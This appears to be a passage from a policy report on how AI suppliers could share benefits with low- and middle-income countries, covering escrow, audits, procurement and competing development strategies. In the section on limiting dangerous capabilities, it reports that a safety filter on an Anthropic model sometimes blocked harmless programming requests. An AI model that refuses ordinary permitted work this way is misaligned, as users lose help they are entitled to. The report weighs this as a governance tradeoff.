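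A stronger version would borrow from software escrow, in which a supplier deposits its source code with a third party that releases it if the supplier goes out of business. An AI company could deposit a model's weights on the same terms, though sharing programmes have not yet done this. A frontier developer would be taking a large financial risk, since a leak would destroy much of the model's commercial value. An export order could also forbid the release just when the customer needed it.

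Governments have long required manufacturers to use local suppliers and staff, with mixed results. Manufacturers have to put in time and supervision at first, and they may later lose some employees to competitors. China could impose such terms because carmakers wanted to sell to its customers. A small country might do better to ask for something specific, such as four local engineers on the team that installs a system, with the right to work for anyone afterwards.

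Evaluation tools that work with any model are cheap by comparison, and local researchers have already built some, including AfroBench and Singapore's SEA-HELM. According to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*, its education programme also starts with research partnerships that measure learning. But these partnerships use OpenAI's own measurement suite, and a ministry would learn more if it could give the same tests to pupils using a competitor's model.

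Independent evaluation of the finished system is much rarer. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over ten years. They found no major funder that makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and so would benefit from a requirement. It completed audits of a child-welfare system and a job-matching system in Latin America, but neither report was published, so a contract that requires an evaluation should also give the evaluator the right to publish it. The main drawback for the supplier is that the results may be embarrassing.

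A frontier company would lose the most by sharing its training methods, because they are among its most valuable secrets. Some open developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI, publish their data and code, and AI Singapore shared its experience with the Indonesian team behind Sahabat-AI. The published offers from OpenAI and Anthropic include nothing similar. Recipients are more likely to get lessons in how to adapt and run models, which reveal fewer secrets and are more useful to most countries.

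### Limits on sharing dangerous capabilities

Safety is a better justification than commercial advantage for some restrictions on sharing. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three parts are redistributing some of the economic gains, transferring technology and building local capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what a recipient country needs before it can benefit.

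Sharing AI capability is largely compatible with preventing its misuse. A supplier could refuse to help anyone design a weapon and still teach nurses to use a chatbot, or help a university adapt a small model to Javanese. The conflict grows at the "train" level of capability, because the methods for training a very capable model are much the same whether its owner wants it for medicine or for cyberattacks. It is also hard to avoid in cybersecurity, because a model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software helps both the hospital and its attackers.

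A limit on a particular capability is fairer than a limit on a whole country, but it has drawbacks too. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 sometimes blocked harmless programming requests. Giving vetted defenders the stronger version, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, can reduce this problem, but somebody has to decide whom to trust. If only the supplier and its government decide, a recipient can't easily tell a safety restriction from a commercial or political one. An agreement could at least require the supplier to name the capability it is withholding, give a reason, and let an outside body review the decision. Adan and colleagues' framework rightly makes safety part of benefit sharing, but a poor country would need rules like these to trust how others apply it.

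### When rivalry helps the recipient

Competition between the United States and China can improve the offers that a country receives. As in an auction, the winner has to beat only the second-best bid, so a supplier with no rival can offer the least that the government will accept. When two suppliers badly want the same contract, each has a reason to add training, longer notice or a local laboratory.

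American rules encourage this kind of bidding. The International Trade Administration told companies that a proposal will generally be stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the United States and from a country of concern. A government with a real Chinese offer is therefore a more attractive target for the programme than one with no alternative. The number of possible bidders is also growing. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are expanding what they offer to poorer countries.

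However, the second bid must be credible, and a threat to choose a Chinese system means little if a ministry's records and software work only with an American cloud. The government also has to bargain before it signs, because each service it builds on one supplier's product weakens its position. And the bidders have to want the country's business, or at least its friendship, enough to pay for it. Kenya has attracted Microsoft, G42 and OpenAI, and CSET names it among the countries where Z.ai's systems can run. That interest was not enough to save the Olkaria data centre, because Microsoft still wanted a purchase guarantee.

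Rivalry can also reduce a country's choices. The American packages exclude Chinese partners, so a government can't easily combine the best parts of both offers in one project. Under the November chip rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. A small exporting country could lose more from those penalties than it would gain by making the two suppliers compete.

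Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect competition between the two powers to concentrate power further unless recipients organise. They see India as a possible leader because it is the largest market open to the big technology companies and the second-largest for OpenAI. India could demand access to frontier models along with the means to develop its own. It is unclear whether India would share those terms with smaller countries, since it is also becoming a supplier.

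Smaller countries could gain some of the same leverage by buying together. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries is worth about $5.4 trillion a year, or 13% of GDP on average, according to *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* (Chia and Ohlenburg, 2026). AI is still a small share of that, but ten health ministries with one list of required terms would be harder to ignore than ten separate customers, and they could share the cost of testing the models.

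### Adoption first

One school of thought, associated with the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank, holds that governments that cannot get everything they ask for should put adoption first. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy badly. Governments can still improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use existing AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* similarly favours "small AI", meaning cheap, task-specific tools adapted to local languages and needs.

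The case is persuasive because many people lack the basic things they need to use AI. Under Development, a newsletter on global poverty, reports that about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. There, 13% of people live outside mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% are covered but don't use it. For the poorest fifth, an entry-level device costs nearly a month's income. A text-message chatbot could reach people who own only a simple phone, but Center for Global Development research found that sending one text message can cost as much as sending 58,775 similar messages over mobile data. Cheaper text messages might therefore help a farmer more than a new national model would.

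Critics reply that a country can adopt AI widely and still build little of its own. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) found that middle-income countries produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, while high-income countries accounted for 87% of notable AI models. *Under Development* accepts the evidence about missing electricity and skills but concludes, more pessimistically, that the gains from using AI are small compared with the gains from owning it, so importers will keep sending money to the few countries that own frontier models.

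Because of those objections, adoption spending should pay for evaluation sets and local developers as well as licences, which adds little to the cost. The objections do not justify delaying adoption, since a clinic that treats more patients is worth having even if a foreign company profits.

### National capability first

The opposing view is that a country should build its own AI because skills come from practice, as Cohen and Levinthal argued. Local developers also have more reason than a foreign company to serve a language with few wealthy speakers. According to CSET, President Macron of France wants the EU to favour European suppliers in public procurement and points out that China and the United States already favour their own.

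Several governments have committed money based on this view. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that India's AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion and that Brazil plans to spend about $4.25 billion through 2028. The largest cloud companies may spend around $690 billion on AI in a single year, and at that rate India's entire budget would last about 16 hours. No poor country will catch up by spending, and one that tries may have to cut more useful spending elsewhere.

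Attracting foreign builders isn't necessarily cheaper. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* warns that countries competing to offer tax breaks for data centres could start a race to the bottom, in which the public carries much of the risk and companies take much of the return. One such tax holiday runs until 2047.

Cost is a much weaker argument against modest ambitions, since InkubaLM and the adapted ultrasound model both needed very little computing power. A country that could never afford a frontier model can still pay a team to run and adapt smaller ones. That team will also need jobs, colleagues and real users, which a government focused on a national flagship could easily fail to provide.

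### Managed interdependence

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, a Brookings Institution report, accept that dependence is a problem but think almost no country can escape it. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government would list what it depends on at each layer of AI, from energy and chips to models and applications, then act where it can make a difference. It would buy from several suppliers and insist on systems that work together and data that can be moved.

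The Brookings report's advice to diversify and keep data portable fits the evidence on switching costs well. A government can write portable software without its own chip factory, and a list of its dependencies would show that two American models share the same political risk. The report also warns that governments can use sovereign AI as an excuse for protectionism or for watching and controlling citizens. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings and would lose business if countries stopped buying from abroad, but the report's advice does not obviously serve them.

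Most poor countries' suppliers hardly depend on them, so "interdependence" is a misleading word for the relationship. France can offer the United States engineers, customers and military cooperation. Malawi has much less to offer, and it also lacks the money and skilled people to maintain two suppliers. It could still start by maintaining two for the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as dispensing medicines or paying pensions, and accept more dependence for the rest.
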